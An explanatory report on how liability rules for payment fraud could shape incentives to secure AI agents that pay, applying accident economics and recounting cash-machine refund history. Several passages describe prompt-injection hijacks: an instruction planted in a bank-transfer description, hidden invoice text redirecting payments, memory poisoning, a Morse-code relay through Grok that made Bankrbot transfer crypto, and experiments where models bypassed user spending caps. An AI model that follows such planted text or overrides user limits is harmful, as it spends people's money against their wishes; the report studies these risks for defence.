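# How liability rules for payment fraud could shape incentives to secure AI agents

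## Who is involved when an AI agent makes a payment, and how can it be hijacked?

Liability rules for payment fraud determine who loses the money when a criminal gets paid. These rules come from laws, contracts with banks or shops, and the private rulebooks of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The loss can fall on the customer, a bank or the merchant, and whoever expects to bear it has a reason to spend money on preventing fraud.

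Lawmakers and card networks wrote most of these rules for payments that a person makes, but software now makes some payments too. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. For example, it can look for a supplier, fill in a form and pay. An outsider who steers the agent can spend its owner's money without stealing a card or a password, and it is unclear who should bear the loss.

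### Card payments and bank transfers

Suppose a customer buys a £60 kettle online. The customer's card comes from a bank, the issuer. The merchant has a contract with another bank, the acquirer, which handles its card payments. At checkout, the merchant sends the card details to the acquirer, which passes a request through the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer, the acquirer credits the merchant, minus fees, and the customer pays the card bill.

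Now suppose the customer never bought a kettle, and a thief used the card. The customer complains to the issuer, which the law usually requires to give a refund, so the issuer bears the loss first. Network rules allow the issuer, in defined circumstances, to reverse the payment through a chargeback. The issuer reclaims the £60 from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the merchant, who has probably shipped the kettle already. The merchant can contest this with evidence, and the network decides the cases that the two banks cannot settle. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss. Financial institutions may also blacklist merchants with unusually many chargebacks, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out.

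A bank transfer involves fewer parties than a card payment. On the customer's instruction, their bank debits the account and sends the money to the recipient's bank, which credits the recipient. There is no acquirer and no chargeback, and with an instant transfer a criminal can empty the receiving account within minutes. The customer bears the loss first, and whether it then shifts to a bank depends largely on how the payment came about.

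If a thief logs in with a stolen password and sends £900 to his own account, the payment is unauthorised because the account holder did not consent to it, and the bank normally has to refund it. If the thief instead poses as the customer's builder, emails "our new bank details" and the customer sends the £900, this is authorised push payment fraud. The customer consented to the amount and the account number, so for a long time the customer usually bore the loss. Britain has required banks to refund many such victims since October 2024. The scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. Faulkner's *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes years of similar disputes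 in the United States over Zelle, an instant transfer service.

The bank's records may show little difference between the two frauds, since both can have a valid login, the same sum and the same destination. Telling them apart depends on what the customer knew and intended, which is already hard to establish when customers make the payment themselves. When an agent pays, the customer may not have thought about that particular payment at all.

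### The companies behind an agent

An AI agent adds its own chain of suppliers to the payment chain. The model provider trains the AI model and supplies it to others. The deployer builds an agent product on that model and offers it to users. The user, who is the bank's customer, gives the agent a task and the power to pay. Other firms supply the tools and data that the agent relies on, such as a digital wallet, a search service, a connection to the user's email or a price feed. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives a similar list and warns that each participant may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary. The user then expects someone to take responsibility, while every contract places it on someone else.

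Two consumer agents that can pay went on sale in autumn 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, announced a personal agent that keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse pays through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Where a shop accepts Link, Muse uses the user's saved payment method. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse reached Britain in November and that each purchase needs separate approval, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a card.

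OpenAI's agents, called Dots, gained the ability to make payments on 13 November, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first only for Pro subscribers in the US. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then supplies a token, a stand-in card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time.

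These approvals matter because a user who must confirm every total has a chance to notice a strange one. The companies also offer some protection after the purchase, but what they describe mostly covers ordinary shopping problems. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* lists damaged or lost items, price drops and returns among Link's protections for Muse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that OpenAI's example of an eligible dispute is a defective item.

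Kantra (2026) reports that Muse runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, so Meta is both model provider and deployer. OpenAI holds both roles for Dots. A company with both roles can respond to a fraud by retraining the model or by redesigning the product around it. A smaller deployer that rents its model can only redesign the product. Users install open-source agents such as OpenClaw themselves, and so do much of the deployer's job. Stripe opened the Link wallet to OpenClaw and to products from outside developers (*Giving agents the ability to pay*), so a single wallet may serve agents of very uneven quality.

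A purchase by Muse can therefore involve six companies besides the user: Meta, Stripe, the issuer, the network, the acquirer and the merchant. Not all of them are willing or ready to deal with agents. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban agents from their platforms. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), banks have to decide whether to accept payments from an agent at all, how to verify that an agent is legitimate, and whether they can check that a payment matches the payer's instructions. Faulkner, who runs the fraud-control company Darwinium, writes that the banks it works with cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer.

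There is also little agreement on who should bear the loss when things go wrong. In a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 39% said the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. Darwinium sells to such leaders, and they have an obvious interest in the answer, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of who should bear the loss.

### Prompt injection

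An agent is hijacked when an outsider causes it to act against its user's wishes. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider places instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them.

Hijacking works because, when an agent handles an email, the language model receives the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of the email together as one run of text. Training has made the model good at following instructions, and although developers try to teach it the difference, no hard barrier stops it from treating a sentence in the email as another instruction. Older banking software does not have this weakness in the same form. It simply stores a payment reference reading "send £900 to this account" as a string of characters.

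Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a target customer €0.02 and wrote a crafted instruction in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked the assistant for recent transactions, the model read the description along with the other records, and the assistant could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack needed no malware and no access to the customer's device. Blue41 has a product to sell, and it found the vulnerability in testing and reports no theft through it. However, the mechanism is not specific to one bank.

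In the Bunq case, the assistant would have misled the customer, who might then have sent a transfer to the criminal. The assistant itself did not move any money. So an attack on software can end in a payment that a person was tricked into making, with that person's approval on record.

Attackers can also hide instructions in places such as white text on a white page, a product review, a file's metadata or a calendar invitation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The attacks included one on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for web browsers, and one that poisoned an agent's memory by planting material in what it stores for later use. Poisoned memory complicates any later inquiry, because the harmful payment may come long after the agent read the text that caused it. Defences exist against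 all of these attacks, but they vary in strength and none is complete.

Ordinary lies can also mislead an agent. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters put up copies of the site. RUSI reports that in June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions. Nothing in that account suggests that the copies contained hidden instructions; ChatGPT mistook a fake shop for a real one, as a person might. An agent that bought from one of the copies would have paid a criminal, and whether that counts as a hijack or bad judgement is debatable.

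### The £900 invoice

The rest of this analysis uses an example adapted from RUSI's. A small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal emails an invoice for £900 that looks like one from a regular supplier but contains hidden instructions to use new bank details. The agent follows them and sends £900 by bank transfer to the criminal's account. The owner has not clicked on anything, and has approved nothing beyond the original decision to let the agent pay. RUSI does not specify who supplies the agent, so this report assumes that it comes from an accounting software company that built it on another company's model.

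| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The business (user) | Its real suppliers and their usual bank details; it never looked at this invoice | Limited the agent to payees already on file; asked to confirm any change of bank details |
| The software company (deployer) | The full text of the invoice, hidden part included, and the record of past payments | Removed hidden text; stopped a document from changing a payee; asked the owner before paying a new account |
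| The model provider | That models sometimes follow planted instructions; little or nothing about this business | Trained the model to resist better; told deployers how often it still fails |
| The business's bank | A valid instruction to pay £900 to an account new to this customer; it never saw the invoice | Delayed a first payment to a new payee; compared the payee's name with the name on the account; contacted the owner |
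| The criminal's bank | Who opened the account and how money moved through it | Checked the account holder's identity more closely; frozen suspicious incoming money |
| The real supplier | Its own correct bank details, and possibly nothing else | Protected its email and agreed a separate channel for changes of bank details |

The deployer's system held both the hidden text and the mismatch with earlier payments, which together revealed the fraud. The bank had neither piece of information, though it was the last party able to stop the money before it left. Some of the bank's usual precautions also depend on a human reading them. A warning that the payee's name does not match the account may prompt an owner to call and check. An agent that has just accepted an instruction to use new payment details may pay anyway, unless the deployer has programmed it to stop.

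The owner's £1,000 limit caps the damage from any one error. But a criminal who knows or guesses the limit will stay under it, and can send the same invoice to thousands of businesses that use the same agent. Each owner sees one small, odd payment, so the deployer, or the model provider behind several deployers, may be the only party able to see the pattern.

### Hijack, mistake or false denial

A payment that the owner never wanted may result from a hijack or from a mistake by the agent. Ashfords gives the examples of an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, one that picks an unsuitable product because a data feed was out of date, and one that reads its instructions differently after a change of model. None of these involves a criminal, and whoever received the money is usually identifiable and can return it.

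The owner may also be lying. In a false denial, they wanted and received the goods but tell the bank that the agent acted alone. Merchants already face similar fraud in ordinary shopping, where customers claim that a parcel never came or send back an empty box. Hogan Lovells expects agents to let dishonest customers repeat the cycle of purchase, complaint and refund in bulk.

The difference matters because different people can prevent each of these. Making an agent more resistant to planted text won't prevent mistakes caused by a stale price feed, and neither that nor fixing the feed will stop a user from lying about what they authorized. But in every case the bank sees valid credentials and a payment within the limit. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who say that agents have taken actions independent of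 user instructions. That description would fit a hijack or a mistake equally well, and a customer falsely denying that they authorized a payment would say much the same.

Better records would help establish what happened in a transaction. Ashfords argues that a provider should be able to reconstruct what the user asked for, what the agent was allowed to do at the time, which data it used, what steps it took, whether anything looked suspicious, and why it did or did not ask for confirmation. Some systems already record part of this. According to Newsroom America, each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of the purchase the user authorised. Such a record should disprove many false claims that a purchase was unauthorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each participant had, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your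 agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol does not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

Even a full log can leave doubt about what happened. The web page that carried the planted text may have changed before anyone checks it. Running the agent again on the same material may not reproduce the payment, because a language model's output can vary between runs. A dishonest user could write the hidden text, email the invoice to the business and then claim to be the victim. The deployer also usually keeps the log, which creates a conflict of interest if the deployer would have to pay for the loss.

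### Hijacks that have cost real money

There are few public cases. The clearest dates from 4 May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a bot that trades cryptocurrency on instructions it receives on the social network X. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives the reported sequence. An X user sent a membership token for Bankrbot's club to a wallet linked to Grok. The user then gave Grok some Morse code to decode and told it to pass the result on to Bankrbot. In plain English, the code was an order to send 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB to a wallet the attacker named, and Bankrbot made the transfer. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, and linked funds were later returned or converted.

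The AI Incident Database puts the value at about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry that its incident monitor marks as AI-generated, gives $150,000 to $200,000 in one place and $155,000 to $180,000 in another. The permanent loss was presumably smaller, because funds were returned.

The attack needed both systems. Grok translated a message, which is harmless in itself, and Bankrbot obeyed an instruction from a source it accepted. No issuer, acquirer or payer's bank was in the chain to refund anyone or reverse the transfer. The case therefore shows that a hijack can move real money, but it offers very little evidence of how a loss would pass between parties in the card system.

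Researchers account for far more of the publicly reported hijacks than criminals do. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes experiments at Cornell Tech and Yale, with no real victims, in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

Several things could explain the gap. Mastercard, summarising a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, says shopping by agents is still in its pilot phase for many banks and retailers. Muse and Dots ask for approval of each purchase, which removes many of the easiest opportunities for attackers. Some hijacks may also have happened already, and banks may have recorded them under other categories, because a bank that cannot tell an agent from its customer cannot reliably count them.

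## Why does bearing a loss change how much a party spends on security?

Nobody can yet measure how a liability rule changes the security of AI agents, because so few thefts through them have been recorded. But economists' model of accidents, developed for cases such as car crashes and dangerous products, applies to payment fraud with some adjustments. In this model, a party buys a precaution when it saves that party more than it costs. A deployer that bears none of the loss when its agent sends £900 to a criminal saves nothing directly by preventing the payment.

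The legal scholar Guido Calabresi began this line of work in the 1960s. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, he thought that accident law should, apart from doing justice, minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, Brown (1973) proved that some liability rules lead parties who consider only their own costs to choose the precautions that are best for everyone combined. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) explains the model for readers with no background in economics, drawing on his fuller 1987 treatment.

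### One party's choice

Suppose that only one party can prevent the loss. Economists use "care" for any costly step that lowers the chance or size of a loss. If x is the amount the party spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident after that spending, and h the harm an accident does, then the total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

In Shavell's example, an accident does harm of 100. Without care, its probability is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total cost of 13, including the expected loss. High care costs 6 and lowers the probability to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents, because the extra 3 spent on high care reduces the expected loss by only 2. Likewise, some fraud would cost more to prevent than it causes in losses, so some loss remains even when everyone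 takes the right amount of care, and somebody has to bear it.

If the party that can take care bears none of the harm, it will spend nothing on care. Two kinds of rule correct this. Under strict liability, the party pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its own costs are then x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so it chooses moderate care. Under a negligence rule, the party pays only if it took less than due care, a standard set by the court. If the court sets due care at the moderate level, the party can spend 3 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15. It again chooses moderate care, but the victim bears the remaining expected loss of 10.

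To apply strict liability, a court only has to know the size of the loss, but to apply negligence it also has to find out what the party did and decide what it should have done. The American judge Learned Hand gave a test for this in 1947. In substance, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than its expected benefit.

### Two parties and a hijacked invoice

When a second party can also take care, at a cost of y, the total becomes

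x + y + p(x, y)h

and the best level of care for each party depends on what the other does. A made-up example based on the £900 invoice shows how much this matters.

A software company (the deployer) has clients (the users) whose agents pay 10,000 invoices a year, each for £900. Criminals hijack 1 in 1,000 of these payments, so the yearly loss is £9,000. The deployer can run a filter that looks for hidden instructions in invoices. The filter costs £2,000 a year and cuts losses by 60%. The users can keep lists of approved payees, which costs them £500 a year in total and halves whatever losses would otherwise occur.

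| Precautions | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| Filter only | £2,000 | £3,600 | £5,600 |
| Lists only | £500 | £4,500 | £5,000 |
| Both | £2,500 | £1,800 | £4,300 |

Using both precautions is cheapest. The lists would stop some of the hijacks that the filter stops, so adding the filter saves only £2,700 with the lists in place, compared with £5,400 without them. The £2,700 saving is still more than the filter's £2,000 cost.

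Now suppose the users bear every loss. They keep lists, because £500 of effort saves them £4,500. The deployer doesn't buy the filter, because all the savings would go to the users. The total is £5,000.

If the deployer bears every loss instead, it buys the filter, which saves it £5,400. But the users are now fully refunded, so they have no financial reason to keep lists. This is moral hazard, where a party has less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. The total is £5,600, which is worse than leaving the loss with the users. In practice, some businesses would keep their lists anyway, since a refund seldom covers the time and trouble a fraud causes.

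Under a 50:50 split, the users keep lists but the deployer doesn't buy the filter. The lists cost the users £500 and save them at least £900 a year. With the lists in place, the filter would prevent £2,700 of losses, but half of that saving would go to the users, so the deployer would spend £2,000 to save itself £1,350. The total cost is again £5,000, and the deployer pays £2,250 a year towards losses without doing anything to prevent them.

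Under a fourth rule, the deployer pays for losses if it had no filter, and otherwise the user pays. The deployer can spend £2,000 on the filter or face losses of at least £4,500, so it buys the filter. The remaining losses fall on the users, who keep lists because £500 of effort saves them £1,800. Both precautions are taken, and the total cost is £4,300. This is a negligence rule with the filter as due care, and card networks used the same kind of rule to spread chip cards.

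The condition can also apply to the users. If they bear the loss when they had no list, and the deployer bears it otherwise, the users keep lists to protect their right to a refund. The deployer then buys the filter because it bears the remaining losses. Lawyers call this strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence.

| Rule | Precautions taken | Deployer's cost | Users' cost | Total cost |
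|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all losses | Lists | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Deployer bears all losses | Filter | £5,600 | £0 | £5,600 |
| 50:50 split | Lists | £2,250 | £2,750 | £5,000 |
| Deployer pays if it had no filter, otherwise users | Both | £2,000 | £2,300 | £4,300 |
| Users pay if they had no list, otherwise deployer | Both | £3,800 | £500 | £4,300 |

The two conditional rules produce the same security at the same total cost, but differ in who bears the residual loss of £1,800. In the model, a pound lost by a bakery counts the same as a pound lost by a software company, so neither rule is preferable. But a bakery that would struggle to absorb a sudden £900 loss has good reason to prefer the rule that leaves the loss with the software company. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) finds that strict liability becomes more attractive when the party causing the harm can tolerate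 risk better than the victim, although this advantage largely disappears if victims can buy insurance at a fair price.

Whoever writes a conditional rule also has to know a lot about both deployers and users. Suppose the filter cost £3,000 instead of £2,000. It would be worth buying if users had no lists, since it would save £5,400, but not if they had them. So a court or card network can't work out what to demand of deployers without knowing what users can do cheaply. Real estimates for either group are much rougher than the numbers here.

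### The least-cost avoider

Policy debates often use a shortcut, which is to put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. The idea appears in Calabresi's work, and it is correct when its assumptions hold. In Shavell's illustration, either of two parties can completely prevent a loss of 100, one by spending 10 and the other by spending 20. It would be wasteful for both to act, and making the first party liable prevents the loss for 10.

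In the invoice example, putting the whole loss on the users costs £700 a year more than the best outcome, because a filter that was worth having goes unused. Yet the users look like the least-cost avoiders. Used alone, their lists prevent £9 of losses for every pound spent, while the filter prevents £2.70. Shavell warns that the idea of a least-cost avoider can mislead in this way whenever both parties ought to take precautions. This is probably usual with AI agents, since no known defence against prompt injection is complete.

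### Why sharing a loss weakens everyone's incentive

No other fixed split of losses would lead the parties to use both the filter and the lists. With the lists in place, the deployer buys the filter only if it bears at least 74% of losses (£2,000 divided by £2,700). With the filter in place, the users keep lists only if they bear at least 28% (£500 divided by £1,800). These shares add up to slightly more than 100%. As the deployer's share rises past 74%, the outcome switches from lists without a filter to a filter without lists.

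This narrow failure depends on the numbers. If the filter cost £1,900, a split of about 71:29 would work. But real security spending is rarely a yes-or-no purchase. A deployer can always test a little more or hire another engineer, and it will stop when the next pound saves it less than a pound. If it bears half the losses, it stops when the next pound prevents less than two pounds of total losses. To get the right amount of care from both parties, each would have to face the whole loss. Shavell derives this result for companies that jointly cause harm but act independently, and says that it holds for any number of them. If a deployer, a model provider, a user and two banks each bore a fifth of the losses, none of them would buy a precaution unless it prevented losses of more than five times its cost.

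Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the same difficulty in joint production. Each member of a team bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it adds to the team's output, so each does too little and relies on the others. Any scheme that divides the whole output among the members has this flaw. Holmstrom concluded that someone outside the team has to run an incentive scheme in which the payments to members do not add up to what they produced. For losses, the equivalent is a scheme in which the parties together pay more than the criminal took, for example through a fine on top of the refund.

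The conditional rules avoid the problem without any extra payment. Together, the parties still pay exactly the amount of the loss, but each party's share depends on what it did. A deployer without a filter bears the entire loss, and if the deployer has a filter, users bear it all. Each party therefore compares the cost of its precaution with the full reduction in losses it would bring. This works only if someone can check whether the deployer had a filter.

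How badly parties free ride also depends on how their defences combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases, including total effort and best shot. In a total-effort system, security depends on the sum of everyone's work, as with a city wall that many builders strengthen. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride, even if one of them could do the work more cheaply. In a best-shot system, only the strongest defence matters, and the same free riding occurs. The theft involving Grok and Bankrbot somewhat resembled a best-shot case, because either system could have stopped the transfer by refusing its part.

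In a weakest-link system, security is only as good as the worst defence. A business that connects several agents to the same bank account has such a system if hijacking any one agent is enough to empty the account. The party with the least to gain from security relative to its costs determines how secure everyone is, and the others gain nothing by doing more. Varian shows that strict liability generally fails here and that a negligence standard is needed, because every party has to take care at once. Making one party liable for the whole loss works in the total-effort case, where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, provided that party has the lowest cost of effort.

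Timing can make free riding worse. Varian finds that security in a total-effort system is no higher, and can be lower, when one party moves first than when both move together. The first party can sometimes do nothing, knowing that the other will have to protect itself. Deployers often move first, since they release a product before users decide how carefully to set it up.

### Care that nobody can verify

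In the invoice example, whether the deployer "had a filter" is a simple fact, but real filters differ in quality, and the difference may be hard for an outsider to see. Suppose the deployer can satisfy the rule with a £200 product that stops nothing. It buys that product, the users keep their lists, and the total is £5,200, which is worse than if the users had borne every loss from the start.

In Shavell's example, a court can often establish how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver checked the rear-view mirror, so a negligence rule encourages safe speeds but does little to encourage mirror checks. Strict liability encourages both, because the driver pays for the accident whatever the cause. For an AI agent, the equivalent of mirror checks might be how often the deployer updates its filter or how quickly it investigates odd payments. The difficulty of observing such precautions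 is a reason to make deployers strictly liable, but users would then take less care. The best rule depends partly on whether the deployer's or the users' unseen precautions matter more.

Zhang and Xu (2026) apply similar reasoning in *Delegation Rights* to agents that operate inside users' accounts. In their model, an agent provider underinvests in safety when the platform or third parties bear some of the harm, because the provider receives only part of the benefit of reducing risk. They propose protecting an agent's access to accounts only if the agent meets verifiable requirements such as explicit authorisation and auditability. The paper covers who may block an agent, not who refunds a theft, and its simulations are illustrative. But like the fourth rule, the proposal depends on outsiders being able to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one.

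Courts can also misjudge the care they do try to measure. According to Shavell, parties then tend to take more care than is worthwhile, in case the court underestimates what they did. A deployer might therefore ask users to confirm so many payments that the agent becomes much less useful.

### Losses that never reach the responsible party

A liability rule changes behaviour only if the party it names expects to pay. Suppose that the deployer is strictly liable, but investigators can trace only 3 in 10 hijacks to its agent. The filter prevents £5,400 of losses but saves the deployer only £1,620, which is less than the filter's £2,000 cost. The textbook correction is to multiply the damages, so that a party that pays for 3 hijacks in 10 pays ten-thirds of the loss each time. The deployer can also pay too much if users falsely blame the agent for purchases they wanted. No filter could prevent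 those losses, so the deployer may raise its prices or withdraw a useful service.

Liability rules that rely on victims to sue can also fail when losses are small. A business that has lost £900 will not spend £1,500 on a lawsuit. In an example from Shavell, a lawsuit costs 200 and the harm is 100, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and the harm occurs every time. If the injurer had expected to be sued, it would have spent 1 on care, cutting the probability of harm to 1% and the expected total cost from 100 to 4. Shavell also cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Bank refunds and chargebacks avoid much of this expense, which is one reason payment rules may affect behaviour more than a right to sue does.

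A party may also be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the liability as $30,000, since they have no more than that to lose.

Young software companies could easily be in this position, because one flaw can affect all their clients at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that criminals exploit an agent to take £900 from each of 5,000 businesses, or £4.5 million in total. A safeguard that costs £10,000 would halve that chance. It would prevent an expected £22,500 of losses, so it is worth having. But a deployer with £1.5 million in assets can lose only that amount. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the deployer an expected £7,500, so it won't pay £10,000 for it.

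Under a negligence rule the same deployer would buy the safeguard, because it would expect to lose £15,000 (1% of £1.5 million) without it and would owe nothing with it. Shavell shows that the judgment-proof problem is generally milder under negligence, because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. But a deployer with £300,000 would skip the safeguard under either rule, because it would expect to lose only £3,000.

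Insurance is only a limited remedy. A person with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else, so they may reasonably buy none. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, require a minimum level of assets, or make a wealthier company liable for losses caused by a poorer one it has some control over. Compulsory cover works best when insurers can verify precautions and charge lower premiums to companies that take them. If insurers can't do this, an insured company has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

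### How much people use agents, and where criminals go

The invoice example holds the number of payments at 10,000, but a liability rule also affects how often people do something risky. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, was the first to separate this from how carefully they do it. Suppose that doing something dangerous requires care costing 3 each time and still causes an expected loss of 10 to others. The first time is worth 40 to the injurer, the second 20 and the third 9. The third isn't worth its full cost of 13, but under a negligence rule a careful injurer pays only the 3 and goes ahead.

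With agents, the party at risk is usually a customer, which changes the result somewhat. With both precautions in place, the remaining loss is £1,800 a year, or 18p per invoice. If the deployer bears it, the price of the service will tend to include the 18p, so users will take it into account when they decide how many payments to hand over. If users bear it, they will take it into account only if they know about it. Users who think hijacks never happen will use the agent too much and won't pay extra for a safer one.

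The model fits fraud less well than accidents because it assumes that only the parties' care affects the probability of harm. A fraudster blocked by a good filter may try another company's customers instead. Suppose half of the £2,700 that the filter saves reappears as losses elsewhere. The true saving is then £1,350, which is less than the filter costs, but the deployer still has an incentive to buy it under the fourth rule. A liability rule that covers only some agents could therefore shift fraud elsewhere at considerable expense.

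Good security can also help people who did not pay for it. If enough deployers use filters, fraud through agents may become unprofitable and criminals may give it up. In Varian's simple model with an attacker, the attacker stops if the defender's costs are low enough relative to what it has at stake, and the defender then does just enough to keep the attacker away. If those costs are too high relative to the stake, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacks continue. Security spending may therefore achieve little until it reaches a certain level and a great deal after that, unlike in the accident model, where returns are steady.

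### Could the parties bargain their way to a better result?

Everything so far assumes that each party acts alone. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) questioned the view, then standard among economists, that a factory should have to pay for the harm its smoke does to its neighbours. If the factory and its neighbours could bargain without cost, they would agree on whatever arrangement was cheapest overall, whoever was initially liable. The law would affect who paid whom but not how much smoke there was.

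In the invoice example, bargaining would likewise bring the total down to £4,300, whether the users or the deployer bear every loss. If the users bear every loss, they could offer the deployer £2,300 to install the filter. The deployer would gain £300, and the users would save £2,700 in losses, leaving them £400 better off. If the deployer bears every loss, it could pay users £1,000 to keep their lists, which would save it £1,800.

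In practice this will seldom happen, because bargaining takes time and effort. If the deployer has 1,000 clients, the filter is worth £2.70 a year to each, and no one will negotiate a contract over £2.70. The filter protects all clients once it is running, so each would also rather let the others pay for it. Users can't easily check that they got what they paid for, and most click through standard terms they had no part in writing.

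Competition could partly replace bargaining. The filter costs 20p per invoice and saves 27p, so informed users would pay the higher price, and the deployer would install it even without liability. Shavell shows that when consumers can observe the risk of each company's product, market pressure alone leads companies to take the right amount of care. But if consumers know only the average risk across all companies, a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for it, so without liability no company will spend more. Someone choosing an accounting agent in 2026 is unlikely to know even the average rate of hijacking.

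Coase's argument applies more strongly between companies. A deployer and a model provider have few counterparties, large sums at stake and lawyers on both sides, so they can agree that one will reimburse the other regardless of the legal rule. A rule that makes the deployer pay may therefore end up costing the model provider, or the reverse. Security improves if they reassign the loss to whichever can prevent it more cheaply. But the company with more bargaining power may also push the loss onto one that can neither prevent it nor afford to pay. Users, who are not part of the negotiation, would then bear whatever that company failed to cover.

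## Did making banks refund customers improve cash machine and card security?

From about 1980, American banks had to refund most disputed withdrawals from cash machines, while British banks usually refused to. Both countries had similar machines and thieves, so the contrast became the best-known real-world test of the idea that whoever bears a loss will work to prevent it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued that British banks grew careless because they seldom had to pay. His evidence is mostly individual cases, with very little numerical data.

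### The American limits

In 1970 Congress limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The question of liability came up again with cash machines and debit cards, because they take money straight from the customer's account. After a fraud, the customer has to get the money back instead of refusing to pay a bill.

In 1977 a national commission on electronic payments proposed a negligence rule. The customer would lose money only if the bank could prove that the customer's negligence had substantially contributed to the theft and that the bank had taken reasonable care. Negligence would cover only writing the PIN on the card, keeping the PIN with the card, or willingly giving them to someone who misused them. A New York judge later quoted the proposal with approval in *Judd v. Citibank* (Marmarellis, 1980).

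Congress chose a simpler rule in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which the Federal Reserve put into effect through Regulation E. The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report a missing card.

| When the customer reports | The most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the theft | $500 |
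| After those 60 days | The amounts above, plus everything the thief takes between the 60th day and the report |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives the example of a thief who steals a card on Monday. The owner notices that day but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner bears $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner bears only $150, because the thief took most of the money before the two days were up.

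Carelessness does not raise these limits. A customer who wrote the PIN on the card owes no more than one who memorised it, and the bank can't set a higher limit in its contract. This is close to strict liability for the bank. Customers only have to report promptly, and the bank often needs that report from them. The date of a phone call is also much easier to check than whether someone shielded a keypad.

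In one such dispute, Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over $800 that the bank said she or someone she had authorised had withdrawn in February and March 1980. Her employer confirmed in a letter that she was at work both times. Citibank produced computer printouts, and a branch manager testified that nobody at the bank could retrieve her code, but also that the system had suffered physical malfunctions. Judge Marmarellis ruled for Judd, declining to hold that a credible witness contradicted by a machine faces "an unmeetable burden of proof".

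*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) traces the American refund rules to this ruling. But the Federal Reserve (1979) issued its first final rules under the Act in March 1979, more than a year before the ruling.

### Phantom withdrawals in Britain

British customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals", which they had not made, had much less protection. Banks routinely told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. A new code of banking practice later put the onus on the banks. But according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, the banks thought it enough to say that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place.

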